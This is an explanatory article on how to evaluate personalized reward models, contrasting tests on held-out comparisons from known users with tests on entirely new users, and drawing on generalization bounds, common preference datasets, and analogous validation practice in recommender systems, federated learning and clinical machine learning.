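# Held-out users versus held-out comparisons in evaluating personalized reward models

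## Personalized reward models and the two ways to hold out data

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score, or reward, to a possible AI response. A higher score means that people are more likely to prefer the response. A personalized reward model scores responses separately for each user, so it can predict which of two responses a particular user will choose. Developers use these scores to train chatbots or to pick the best of several candidate answers. Researchers can test a personalized reward model on new choices by people whose earlier choices were used in training (held-out comparisons), or on choices by people who were not part of training (held-out users). A model can do well on the first test and fail the second, so readers need to know which test was used to interpret a reported accuracy.

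### From choices to scores

Reward models are trained on comparisons, in which one person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In an early example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues showed hired labelers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which summary was better. They then added a final layer to a language model so that it output a single number, and trained the model until the summaries people chose tended to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. They used that number as the reward in reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system so that it earns more reward, to train a second model, which wrote summaries people liked.

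A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The formula thus allows for people sometimes choosing the lower-scoring response. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If A leads by 2, the penalty is 0.13 when the person picks A and 2.13 when they pick B.

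The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both does not change the result. *PerSPL* (2026), a paper on learning personal preferences from a mix of labeled and unlabeled responses, points out that comparisons therefore do not set a common scale across prompts. A score of 3 on one question does not necessarily mean a better answer than a score of 2 on another.

### One model for people who disagree

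The usual practice is to train one population model on everyone's pooled comparisons, so an answer gets the same score for every user. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer the first of two answers and 49% prefer the second. Always giving the first answer disappoints 49% of users every time, while varying the answer in proportion to those shares disappoints everyone about half the time. A system that knew who was asking could, in principle, give each user the answer they prefer.

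Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the population model's best-fitting scores for a 51 to 49 split differ by only 0.04. This gap implies near-indifference, although nobody in the example is indifferent. More comparisons from the same population would make the estimate of the gap more precise but would not correct the mismatch.

Real disagreement is usually less stark, and it varies across users. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that at least one of the five most prolific labelers of the Reddit summaries dissented on 49% of the comparisons. The majority's choice still matched each labeler's own choice between 81% and 87% of the time, which leaves personalization little to add. Among eight simulated users, the match ranged from 33% to 93%, so a model that followed the majority would do worse than chance for some of them. Barreto and colleagues caution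 that where people do agree, a model that distinguishes between them gains nothing and generally needs more training data to reach the same error.

### A weighted sum with personal weights

Several groups settled on the same remedy at about the same time, among them Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, Barreto and colleagues, and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025). They write a user's score as a weighted sum:

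score of response y to prompt x, for user u = w₁·f₁(x, y) + w₂·f₂(x, y) + … + wₖ·fₖ(x, y)

The functions f₁ to fₖ are the same for everyone, and the weights w₁ to wₖ belong to user u. Each function can be thought of as measuring some quality of a response, and each weight as how much the user cares about that quality. The functions make up the model's shared parameters, and the weights make up its user parameters. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, describe each response by 4,096 numbers taken from an existing reward model. With eight functions, the model has 32,768 shared parameters and only eight for each user. Since the shared parameters stay fixed when a new user arrives, it is plausible to estimate that user's weights from a handful of comparisons.

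Bose and colleagues require each user's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1. The weights therefore cannot penalize a response for a quality, so a person who dislikes long answers needs a separate function that rewards short ones. Eldagla and colleagues allow negative weights, so two users can rank the same pair in opposite ways with a single function. The functions also need not match any quality with a name. When the weights are unrestricted, one can blend the functions and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any prediction.

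Some personalized models take a different form. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, have a language model write a short description of the user from past comparisons, then put that description in the prompt of a model that judges new comparisons. The data needed to test such a model divide in the same way.

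### The four parts of the data

Developers can split the data in two ways, by user and by comparison. The split by user separates known users, whose comparisons the developers use in training, from new users, whose comparisons they leave out of training. The split by comparison divides the comparisons of every user, known or new, into those the model may learn from and those used only for scoring.

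| | The model may learn from these | These serve only for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Known users | Training comparisons, which determine the shared parameters and these users' weights | Held-out comparisons, which are further choices by the same people |
| New users | Support set, a few comparisons from which to estimate the newcomer's weights | Query set, the newcomer's remaining comparisons |

The held-out-comparisons test measures accuracy in the upper right cell, and the held-out-users test measures it in the lower right. The held-out-users test imitates a cold start, in which a system serves a person about whom it has little or no data. The support set can be empty, and *PerSPL* separates this "zero-shot" case from the "few-shot" one, in which every user supplies some comparisons.

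Both tests were in use by 2010, when *Efficient Matrix Completion with Gaussian Models*, a paper on predicting film ratings, applied them under the names "weak" and "strong" generalization. Barreto and colleagues call them intra-user and inter-user generalization, and many papers on reward models refer to seen and unseen users.

### The datasets that recur

Five sources of comparisons appear again and again in this work.

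- PRISM comes from Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, who recorded 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants rated responses from 1 to 100, often on contested subjects, and researchers convert the ratings into comparisons.
- Reddit TLDR is the set of summary comparisons described above. Stiennon and colleagues reported 64,832 of them, and Dong and colleagues list 179,000 in the version they used. It has few labelers, but many of them made thousands of choices.
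- PersonalLLM, by Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, has 10,402 prompts with eight responses each and no human users. Each simulated user is a random weighting of ten existing reward models, so the weighted-sum form is true of these users by construction.
- Community Alignment, by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in five countries. (The figure of 15,000 people that sometimes accompanies it belongs to a separate survey in the same paper.)
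- Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, had gathered more than 240,000 votes by early 2024.

These datasets differ most in how much data they hold about each person. The median annotator made 67 comparisons in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM. Chatbot Arena has even less data per person. Ryan and colleagues started from a release with 33,000 conversations by 13,383 users, about two and a half each, and only 131 users passed their filters. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) explain in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that the site's voter identifier comes from a network address, so a family behind one router may count as one user.

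The table of users and comparisons also has less overlap between users than a table of film ratings, where thousands of people rate the same film. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, and each prompt has a single annotator, so a model has to infer that two participants disagree from their choices on different prompts. Community Alignment is the exception among large datasets of human chatbot comparisons, with 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged.

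### Accuracy, and whose accuracy

Nearly all of this work reports pairwise accuracy, the share of scored comparisons in which the model gave the higher score to the response the person chose. Random guessing scores 50%. A score difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 5, and the measure ignores the probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula. The highest achievable accuracy is below 100% because people do not always repeat their choices. Dong and colleagues note that without repeated questions it is difficult to measure how far below 100% this limit is.

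There are two ways to summarize a model's accuracy across many users. The first is to compute each user's accuracy and take the mean over users. The second is to pool all the comparisons and compute the share the model gets right. Suppose a model gets 160 of one user's 200 comparisons right, and 4 of another user's 10. The mean over users is 60%, while the pooled accuracy is 78%. The mean over users describes how well the model serves a typical user. Pooled accuracy describes how often the model is right on a typical comparison, so users with many comparisons dominate it.

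How testers split the data affects how much each person counts. *Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022), a set of guidelines for testing recommender systems, points out that holding out a fixed share of each person's history gives more weight to people with longer histories. In the PRISM split that Eldagla and colleagues used, users had 8 to 32 scored comparisons, so under pooling the most active person counted four times as much as the least active. The same choice arises in training, where Bose and colleagues weight users equally by dividing each user's total penalty by that user's number of comparisons, whereas Eldagla and colleagues pool.

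Averaging over users better matches a claim about serving people, but each user's accuracy is noisy, even when the mean over a thousand people is steady. The median user in that PRISM split had 15 scored comparisons, so a single answer changes that user's accuracy by almost 7 points.

### Three users

A weighted-sum model with two shared functions, one for brevity and one for warmth, shows how much the two tests can differ. Training has given Ana weights of 1 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth, and Ben weights of −0.5 for brevity and 1 for warmth. The model stores these weights under their names. Chloe is a new user, so the model has no learned weights for her.

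In one held-out comparison, response A has brevity 2 and warmth 0, and response B has brevity 0 and warmth 1. For Ana, A scores 2 and B scores 0.2, so the model predicts with 86% probability that she will pick A. For Ben, A scores −1 and B scores 1, so the model predicts with 88% probability that he will pick B. Both predictions are correct. A population model would have predicted the same response for both users and been wrong about one of them. If Ana and Ben have five held-out comparisons each and the model is right on nine of the ten, it scores 90% on the held-out-comparisons test.

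Chloe is a new user, so the list has no entry for her and the model lacks the two weights it needs to compute her score. Her accuracy is undefined rather than low, because there is no prediction to score. *Modeling Online Behavior in Recommender Systems* (2020) describes the same problem in recommenders that store a representation of each user and so cannot produce outputs for people who were absent from training. The method that Dong and colleagues found most accurate on known users also looks up a learned vector by the user's identifier, and they list it as unable to adapt to new users.

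To make a prediction for Chloe, the tester has to add a rule for choosing her weights. One rule averages Ana's and Ben's weights, which gives her 0.25 and 0.6. On the comparison above, that puts B ahead by 0.1, a prediction barely better than a coin toss. Another rule estimates her weights from a support set. The held-out-users test also measures whichever rule the tester picks, while the 90% doesn't measure it. Chloe may also care only about whether an answer names its sources, not about brevity or warmth. In that case no pair of weights will fit her, and no number of further comparisons from Ana and Ben would have revealed the problem.

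## Deciding which kind of generalization to measure

The 90% score for Ana and Ben and the missing score for Chloe answer different questions, so whoever designs a test has to choose the question first. Barreto and colleagues state both questions formally. Let ℓ be the loss on one comparison, a penalty for a poor prediction, and let H be a user picked at random from the population that the model should serve. Then:

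intra-user loss = average of ℓ when H is one of the people who supplied the training comparisons

inter-user loss = average of ℓ when H can be anyone in the population

The intra-user and inter-user losses both average over prompts and responses beyond the training data. The held-out-comparisons test estimates the intra-user loss, and the held-out-users test estimates the inter-user loss. The second match is not exact, because the inter-user loss covers the whole population, including the training users, whom the test leaves out. In a service with millions of users, the training users are too few to matter. In a tool for 200 employees, 150 of whom supplied training data, those 150 account for three quarters of the inter-user average, so a test on new users alone would misstate it.

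A population model can be scored on both tests and is their natural baseline, but Barreto and colleagues argue that it achieves neither kind of generalization because it does not distinguish between users.

### Why more comparisons from the same people stop helping

Any test uses a sample, and the two kinds of loss differ in what makes a sample large enough. In their Proposition 1, Barreto and colleagues consider m users who each make n comparisons. They bound the distance between the average loss on this sample, L_S, and the inter-user loss, L_D. With probability at least 1 − δ,

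|L_D − L_S| ≤ (1/3m) · [ g + √( g² + 18·g·m·(W/n + B) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ)

The number δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. At 95% confidence δ is 0.05 and g is 3.69.

W is the within-user variance, which measures how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, averaged over people. The formula divides W by n, so W contributes less as each user makes more comparisons.

B is the between-user variance, which measures how much people's average losses differ. B is not divided by n, so as n grows without limit, W/n vanishes but B remains, and the bound approaches (1/3m) · [ g + √(g² + 18·g·m·B) ]. Only a larger m can lower this limit. As m grows, the whole bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m, whatever the value of n.

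The proof shows where the floor comes from. It first averages each user's n losses into one number. These m numbers are independent of one another because the users are independent draws from the population, and each has variance W/n + B. Bernstein's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, then limits the probability of an error larger than ε to

2 · exp( −m·ε² / (2(W/n + B) + 2ε/3) )

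Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula. However many comparisons Ana makes, she contributes one number to the average. A thousand of her choices give a precise estimate of the model's accuracy for Ana, but no information about how much she differs from Chloe.

### A budget of 2,000 comparisons

Suppose W is 0.20 and B is 0.02. The proof requires only that the loss lie between 0 and 1, so ℓ can be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. With these variances, the model is then wrong on about a third of all comparisons, and its accuracy has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points across users.

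With 20 users and 100 comparisons each, W/n is 0.002 and B + W/n is 0.022. Then 18·g·m·0.022 is 29.2 and g² is 13.6, so the square root of their sum is 6.54. Adding g and dividing by 3m = 60 gives 0.171. The same steps give the other rows below.

| Users | Comparisons per user | Total comparisons | Bound on the error, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.198 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.171 |
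| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.167 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.129 |
| 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 0.035 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.029 |

With 2,000 comparisons from 20 users, a measured accuracy of 67% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 50% to 84%. With the same number of comparisons from 500 users, the range narrows to 3.5 points either way. Fifty users with four comparisons each also give a tighter bound than 20 users with unlimited comparisons. With five users, the number of Reddit labelers whose disagreements Dong and colleagues counted, even unlimited comparisons can't bring the bound below 0.55, which rules out almost nothing.

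These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the bound has to hold for any distribution of losses. If B were zero, 2,000 comparisons from 20 users would be as good as 2,000 independent draws, but the formula would still give at least 0.123. The usual approximate 95% margin, 1.96 · √((W/n + B)/m), is 6.5 points for 20 users with 100 comparisons each and 2.3 points for 500 users with four each. By that measure, spreading the budget over more users makes the estimate almost three times as precise, rather than five times.

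The bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a different person, so Barreto and colleagues advise collecting data that way, though they grant that it may not be feasible. This advice suits the comparisons used for scoring, but it suits the training data much less well. If each person appears only once, no two choices come from the same person, and the data are no more informative than pooled comparisons without names. A model could not learn from them that some people consistently prefer short answers. Training users and support sets need several comparisons per person, but the query sets can be small if there are many new users.

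B also depends on the model. A population model that follows the majority may be accurate for most people and inaccurate for those who disagree with the majority, which makes B large. A personalized model that serves both groups equally well has a smaller B. The same test users may therefore yield a more precise accuracy estimate for the personalized model than for the population model.

### What the bound assumes

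The users must be independent draws from the population the model will serve. Five hundred paid annotators give a tight bound for people like them, but that bound does not account for differences between annotators and customers. Each user's comparisons must also be independent given the user. Datasets that turn ratings into comparisons can violate this assumption, because two comparisons may share a response and its rating. The n comparisons then carry less information than n independent ones.

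Proposition 1 also assumes that the model was fixed before anyone collected the sample, so it suits a test set better than a training set. For a model fitted to the sample itself, Barreto and colleagues prove a second bound, on how much worse the fitted model is than the best model in its family. In this bound g becomes ln(2N/δ), where N is the number of models needed to approximate every member of the family to a chosen tolerance. If N is a million, g rises from 3.7 to 17.5. The second bound also has an extra factor of two and an added allowance for the tolerance. Both bounds depend on the number of users in the same way.

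The formula is undefined for Chloe until the model has some way of choosing her weights. Barreto and colleagues solve this by treating adaptation as part of the model. For each prediction about a new user, the model draws a few of that user's comparisons, fits the weights to them with the shared parameters frozen, and then predicts. Proposition 1 applies to this whole procedure. The second bound would also require training to work this way, but in their experiments the researchers fitted the training users' weights together with the shared parameters and adapted to new users afterwards.

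Testers also usually draw one support set per new user and use it for all of that user's query comparisons. An unrepresentative support set then harms every prediction for that user, and adding more query comparisons does not average out the error. This error adds to B, so it too shrinks only with more users.

Having many users is also not enough if they are all alike. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) analyzes the weighted-sum model in a system that keeps learning from a finite set of users. Kang measures regret, the reward lost by giving users something other than their best response. Total regret provably stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs, if the users' weights together cover every direction in the shared functions that could change the best response. Otherwise, regret keeps growing at least logarithmically for every learner in the class Kang considers.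 The proof assumes that the weighted-sum form is true and that each user's best response beats the next best by a minimum margin.

Kang's theorems concern known users, since everyone in the set supplies feedback, but their implication for new users is at least as serious. Training on a thousand users who are all indifferent to sources would prepare the model for Chloe no better than training on Ana and Ben did.

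### Weak and strong generalization in recommender systems

Researchers on recommender systems faced this choice in the 1990s. Breese, Heckerman and Kadie (1998), in *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering*, compared algorithms on website visits, television viewing and film ratings. They divided the users into a training set and a test set, then split each test user's votes into those the algorithm could observe and those it had to predict, equivalent to support and query sets. Depending on the run, the algorithm observed two, five or ten votes, or all but one.

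The terms "weak" and "strong" generalization come from Benjamin Marlin. In *Modeling User Rating Profiles For Collaborative Filtering* (2003), he tested weak generalization by holding out one rating from each training user. He tested strong generalization by training on every rating from one group of people and then predicting one held-out rating for each member of another group. On the larger of two film datasets, the groups had 30,000 and 5,000 people, respectively. His 2004 thesis, *Collaborative Filtering*, describes strong generalization as overlooked in earlier work and credits Breese and colleagues with popularizing the weak protocol, although their paper describes a split by user.

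The choice of test determined which methods Marlin could compare. The aspect model stores separate probabilities for every training user, so it could be used only in the weak test. There, on the smaller dataset, its lowest error did not differ significantly from that of Marlin's new model. In the strong test, the new model beat the remaining methods.

According to Marlin, strong generalization is the result that matters for online services that cannot refit the model each time a user rates an item. The same criterion applies to reward models, since a developer who trains the shared parameters every few months will serve many people who joined after the last training run.

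The word "strong" can mislead, however, because these tests are far from a cold start. Every user in these datasets had at least 20 ratings, and the model was given all but one of them. Breese and colleagues came closer to a cold start by supplying only two ratings per user.

### Two gaps in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices, or clients, train a model together without sharing their data. Most clients may never take part in training, so developers need to know how the model performs for those that did not. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues, 2021) separates two drops in performance. The out-of-sample gap is the drop from a participating client's training data to new data from the same client. The participation gap is the further drop from participating clients to clients that took no part. Later theoretical papers,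 including *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) and *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* (2026), keep this division.

To measure both gaps, Yuan and colleagues hold out some clients entirely, for example 20%, and then hold out some of each remaining client's data. Measuring the participation gap requires both splits. Holding out only data within clients gives no result for new clients, and holding out only clients allows just a comparison between training data and new clients, which mixes the two gaps.

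On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories that the researchers divided among artificial clients, accuracy was 99.8% on training data, 57.2% on new data from participating clients and 54.2% on data from other clients. The difference between the last two figures, the participation gap, accounts for only 3.0 points of the 45.6-point total drop. Across six tasks, this gap ranged from 0.3 to 3.0 points.

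These small gaps do not predict small gaps for reward models, because the tasks were recognizing images and predicting text, where people largely agree on the right answer, and every client received the same model. The method still applies to reward models. Yuan and colleagues note that it also works when each client fine-tunes the shared model, and the participation gap then compares performance after fine-tuning. For a personalized reward model, this participation gap is the seen-unseen gap.

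Two of their experiments bear on how to design a split. In the first, they kept the total amount of training data from a set of handwritten digits fixed and varied how it was divided, from 5% of clients with 128 examples each to 80% of clients with eight each. Spreading the data over more clients improved results for new clients, as Proposition 1 would suggest, and also for participating ones.

The second experiment used the same kind of images but created artificial clients by giving each one a different mix of digits. These mixes differed more than those of the real writers, yet the participation gap almost disappeared, because every artificial client had digits in everyone's handwriting. Simulated users in a test of a reward model can likewise differ a great deal and still lack the differences that make new people hard to predict.

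### Records and people in clinical machine learning

Medical researchers use data from phones and wearable sensors to detect disease, and usually have many records per person. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways to split such data. Record-wise validation assigns records to training and testing at random, so the same person often appears in both. Subject-wise validation puts all of a person's records in either training or testing.

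They tried both record-wise and subject-wise validation on 10,299 smartphone recordings of 30 people sitting, standing, lying down, walking, or going up or down stairs. The task was to identify the activity. Under record-wise validation the error was about 2%, even with data from only two people. Under subject-wise validation it was 27% with two people and 9% with 30, and fell to about 7% when more of the 30 were used for training in each round.

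The researchers then reviewed 62 published studies that predicted clinical outcomes and found that 28 had used record-wise validation. Among the 47 studies that reported a usable figure, the median error was 5.6% with record-wise validation and 13% with subject-wise validation. The studies also differed in other ways, so the review alone doesn't establish that the validation method caused the whole difference. In simulated patients, where the researchers could compute the true error, the subject-wise estimate was closer to it.

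An invented example in the paper illustrates the mechanism. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 meters per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed does not separate the two groups. But if nine of a person's ten records are in the training data, a model can identify the person by speed and output the diagnosis from those records. Its record-wise accuracy is 100%, while its subject-wise accuracy is about 50%.

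This warning applies only partly to reward models. A diagnostic model shouldn't score well by recognizing patients, because in the clinic it will be used on new ones. A personalized reward model, however, is supposed to recognize Ana and use what her earlier choices revealed. Its accuracy on her held-out comparisons is a fair estimate for Ana, and is misleading only if someone quotes it for Chloe. Saeb and colleagues make a similar distinction. For predicting the future state of a patient already in the training data, they recommend training on that patient's earlier records and testing on later ones.

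Two reviewers of the paper published their reservations in Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. Max Little argues that removing a whole person from a small dataset can remove a pattern that no one else shows, so subject-wise validation may overstate the error. He suggests running both kinds of validation and treating an unexpected difference between the results as a sign that the model relies on identity. Some difference is expected for a personalized reward model, so a difference alone does not indicate a fault. But his first point still applies, because a held-out-users test on 20 people measures a model trained on fewer than 20, and one trained on thousands might serve new users much better.

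Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, advises against testing on one case at a time and recommends test sets of 10% to 20% of the data. For reward models, this advice favors holding out a sizable group of users together.

### New users who supply comparisons

In the clinical studies, the model receives a new patient's sensor readings but no diagnosis to learn from. In the main experiments of Yuan and colleagues, a new client also supplies nothing before the test. Both results correspond to an empty support set. A new user of a personalized reward model normally supplies some comparisons, as in the tests of Breese and colleagues and Marlin. This support set is an exception to the strict rule that no data from a test person may reach the model.

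A model's accuracy on held-out users depends on the size of the support set, the comparisons each new user provides. In a simulation by Barreto and colleagues, accuracy for new users rose from 55% with one comparison to 77% with 30. An accuracy of 55% is barely better than guessing, while 77% might justify a personalized service, so a tester has to decide in advance how many comparisons a real new user would be willing to make.

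## Testing known users on comparisons they have not rated

A held-out-comparisons test needs no support set because training has already fitted weights for every user in the test. The tester still has to choose which of each user's comparisons to hold out, and a careless choice can raise the score without improving the model.

### The procedure in order

1. Choose users with enough comparisons to divide. For their test on Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues kept English-language data and people with at least 50 usable comparisons, then sampled 200 of them.
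2. Group each person's comparisons by prompt, or by turn in a conversation, and assign whole groups to training, validation or test. Eldagla and colleagues put 20% of turns in validation and 20% in test.
3. Fit the shared parameters and the users' weights together on the training comparisons. Each of Ana's choices then adjusts both the shared functions and her own weights. Bose and colleagues write this as a single minimization over both.
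4. Use the validation comparisons to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step.
5. Score each person's test comparisons with that person's own weights, and score the population model on the same comparisons.

The first step excludes people who made only a few comparisons, so the test measures accuracy only for active users. The 200 people in the Community Alignment sample made a median of 225 comparisons each, versus 67 for the whole dataset.

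Validation can mislead when the differences between settings are small. Eldagla and colleagues ran 33 trials: four learning rates, 25 combinations of two penalties on large weights, and the four learning rates again. Changing only the random starting values moved validation accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while the penalty combinations differed by about 0.1 point. They therefore gave every trial the same starting values, so that the search would not pick a setting just because it had favorable ones.

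Researchers should not use test comparisons to choose settings. This is harder to check when a benchmark keeps its test answers private. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) reports results on a benchmark's official validation sets because the organizers withhold the test sets. Readers of such scores should check which data the researchers used for tuning.

### Why whole prompts must stay together

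Suppose Ana rates four responses to one prompt at 90, 70, 40 and 20, which gives six comparisons. If a random split puts the first against the second, the second against the third, and the third against the fourth in training, the other three comparisons follow from these. A model that scores the four responses in the right order gets the other three right, even if it has learned nothing about why Ana prefers the first.

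A reward model can have enough parameters to memorize a score for each response it is trained on. Eldagla and colleagues built a synthetic dataset of 60 prompts with 20 responses each, 1,200 texts in all, and had 60 simulated users compare responses from that pool. The model represents each text as 4,096 numbers, and a weighted sum of that many numbers can in principle give each of the 1,200 texts any score. Each user made 240 comparisons, about four per prompt, so a random split of individual comparisons would have put many of the same texts in both the training and test sets.

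Eldagla and colleagues held out whole prompts with all their responses. They point out that if individual comparisons are held out instead, a trained model can memorize which response wins, while an untrained baseline does not benefit. This inflates the reported gain over the baseline. A personalized model may benefit more than a population model, because it can also memorize different winners for users who disagree.

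The Community Alignment split held out whole conversation turns. Holding out whole conversations would be stricter, because the prompt for a later turn usually contains the earlier exchange. But each person may have few conversations to split. PRISM has about five per person, so a 20% share would be one conversation each.

### Prompts that other people have rated

Even if all of Ana's comparisons on a prompt are kept together in the test set, the model may have trained on other people's choices between the same responses. Suppose ten people judged a prompt and the tester splits each person's history separately, holding out 20% of prompts at random. If the prompt lands in Ana's test set, the chance that it was also held out for the other nine people is 0.2⁹, about one in two million, so the model has almost certainly trained on someone's judgment of it.

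To make a prompt new, the tester has to remove it from every user's training data. There are then four possible tests, depending on whether the user and the prompt appeared in training.

| | Known prompt (other people's choices on it are in training) | New prompt (absent from training) |
|---|---|---|
| Known user | Can the model fill in a missing choice, using this person's other choices and other people's choices on the same responses? | Do the person's learned weights carry over to responses the model has never scored? |
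| New user | Can a few comparisons place a newcomer among people who already judged these responses? | Can the model serve a newcomer who asks something new? |

The known-prompt column suits a film service, where customers keep choosing from the same catalog. Marlin's weak generalization test falls in this column. Chatbot users write their own prompts, so the new-prompt column is closer to how people will use a personalized reward model.

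PRISM and Chatbot Arena therefore fall almost entirely in the new-prompt column, while Community Alignment needs more care because some of its prompts have many judges. With simulated users, the designer can choose which cell to test. *PerSPL* divides PersonalLLM's prompts into 9,402 for training and 1,000 for testing, and scores every user on the test prompts. Barreto and colleagues made about three passes over their 60,829 training examples, drawing a random simulated user to judge each example on each pass. Several users could therefore judge the same training prompt, but the 985 test examples were separate.

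Comparing cells in the same row shows how much the model relies on familiar responses, and comparing cells in the same column gives the seen-unseen gap. The difference between known users on known prompts and new users on new prompts mixes both effects.

Error on known users and error on new users can also move in opposite directions. When Barreto and colleagues added training users while keeping the number of comparisons per user roughly constant, error on the training users tended to rise, while error on new users fell. They explain that the model has to fit each additional user's preferences along with everyone else's. A tester who chose the number of training users by accuracy on known users would have stopped adding them too early to get the best accuracy on new users.

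### Random or chronological division

A tester can hold out prompts at random from a person's history or hold out the latest ones. A random split estimates accuracy at a typical point in the recorded period, while a chronological split estimates accuracy on the person's next choices, which a service provider needs to know for its existing customers.

*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) is one of the first benchmarks for personalized language models with separate splits for new users and for later behavior. Its seven tasks include predicting which of two papers a researcher will cite and writing a headline in a journalist's style. The user-based split puts different people in training and test. The time-based split keeps the same people in both and tests on their most recent items, with older items as their history. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through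 Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) uses the time-based split to study recency, since a real system can draw only on documents a user has already created.

The time-based split isn't necessarily easier than the user-based one. On the citation task, a language model without the user's history was right 51.8% of the time under the user-based split and 62.8% under the time-based split. With items from the history in its prompt, it was right 73.4% of the time under the user-based split and 71.4% under the time-based split. Both splits supply the user's history when the model makes a prediction, so a new user is at little disadvantage. The two test sets also contain different people and papers, so the differences between the splits cannot be attributed to time or to the users being new.

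*LongLaMP* (2024), a benchmark for longer texts, reports similar results. It uses ROUGE-1, which measures the word overlap between the model's text and the user's. Adding a relevant item from the user's history raised the score for emails by 0.178 under the user-based split and by 0.116 under the time-based one. The effect was also less favorable under the time-based split on the other three tasks, and it was negative for abstracts.

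There is better evidence that the order of a person's history carries information. In the time-based citation task, Salemi and colleagues found that a model was right 69.1% of the time when given the person's most recent item and 65.7% when given a random item from the same history. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that gives more weight to recent items when it tags films as a particular user would. Removing all information about time and order lowered its accuracy from 75.1% to 71.4%. A model without personalization scored 59.5%, so this information accounted for about a quarter of the gain from personalization. The effect was smaller for writing the titles of scholarly articles.

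If recent behavior predicts the next choice best, splitting a person's comparisons at random makes the test too easy, because the model trains on choices the person made just before and just after each test comparison. A live service never has the later ones. It is unclear how much this matters for reward models, since these measurements come from tagging, citation and writing tasks.

*PerSPL* uses real chatbot comparisons from Chatbot Arena. It removes ties, splits each active user's ordered comparisons into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and keeps the 38 people with at least 25 training comparisons. If the order follows the dates of the votes, the test set holds each person's latest choices. It has 571 comparisons, about 15 per person. Each run uses half of the 38 people as known users, which leaves roughly 285 comparisons for the known-user score. At an accuracy near 80%, the 95%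 margin of error on that many comparisons is about ±4.6 points, before accounting for differences between people. The paper lists robustness to changes over time as outside its scope.

When a person's comparisons are divided chronologically, a lower score on the later ones may mean that their tastes changed, or only that they asked about new subjects or saw answers from newer chatbots. Running both kinds of division on the same data shows how much time matters, but not which of these causes is responsible.

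Dividing each history at its own 80% mark also lets the model train on choices made after the ones it is tested on. If Ana stopped voting in March and Ben continued until December, Ben's choices from June can shape the shared functions used to predict Ana's choices from February. A single cutoff date for everyone prevents this, but it turns people who joined after that date into new users and leaves no test comparisons for people who stopped before it.

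### Variational preference learning

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that looks ready for new users. A network called an encoder summarizes a few of a person's comparisons as a short list of numbers, with an estimate of its uncertainty. The reward model uses that list to score responses, instead of looking up the person's weights by name. Anyone who supplies a few comparisons can therefore get personalized scores, unlike Chloe in the three-user example.

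Their largest test with language models had four simulated users. The data came from UltraFeedback, a public set of AI responses rated for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, and each user judged by one of the four ratings. They removed the comparisons on which all users agreed or were indifferent. For each prediction, the encoder received two to eight of the user's other comparisons from a pool of 100. The method's accuracy was 61.49%, against 53.48% for a population model.

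Barreto and colleagues point out that the four users in this test were the same four who supplied the training data. The encoder wasn't given the user's name, but it only had to identify which of the four had made the sample comparisons, which is much easier than estimating unfamiliar preferences. The 8-point gain is evidence that the method can tell conflicting preferences apart and use the right ones, but only for known users.

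To compare their own weighted-sum model on equal terms, Barreto and colleagues trained it on the same four users and set aside 250 training examples. They then discarded each user's learned weights and fitted new ones to between two and eight of those examples. They repeated this with five random draws for each size, and accuracy on the test comparisons averaged 61.61%. Because the two procedures differ in detail, the gap of 0.12 points amounts to a tie. The users were still not new to the model, because its shared functions were trained on their comparisons.

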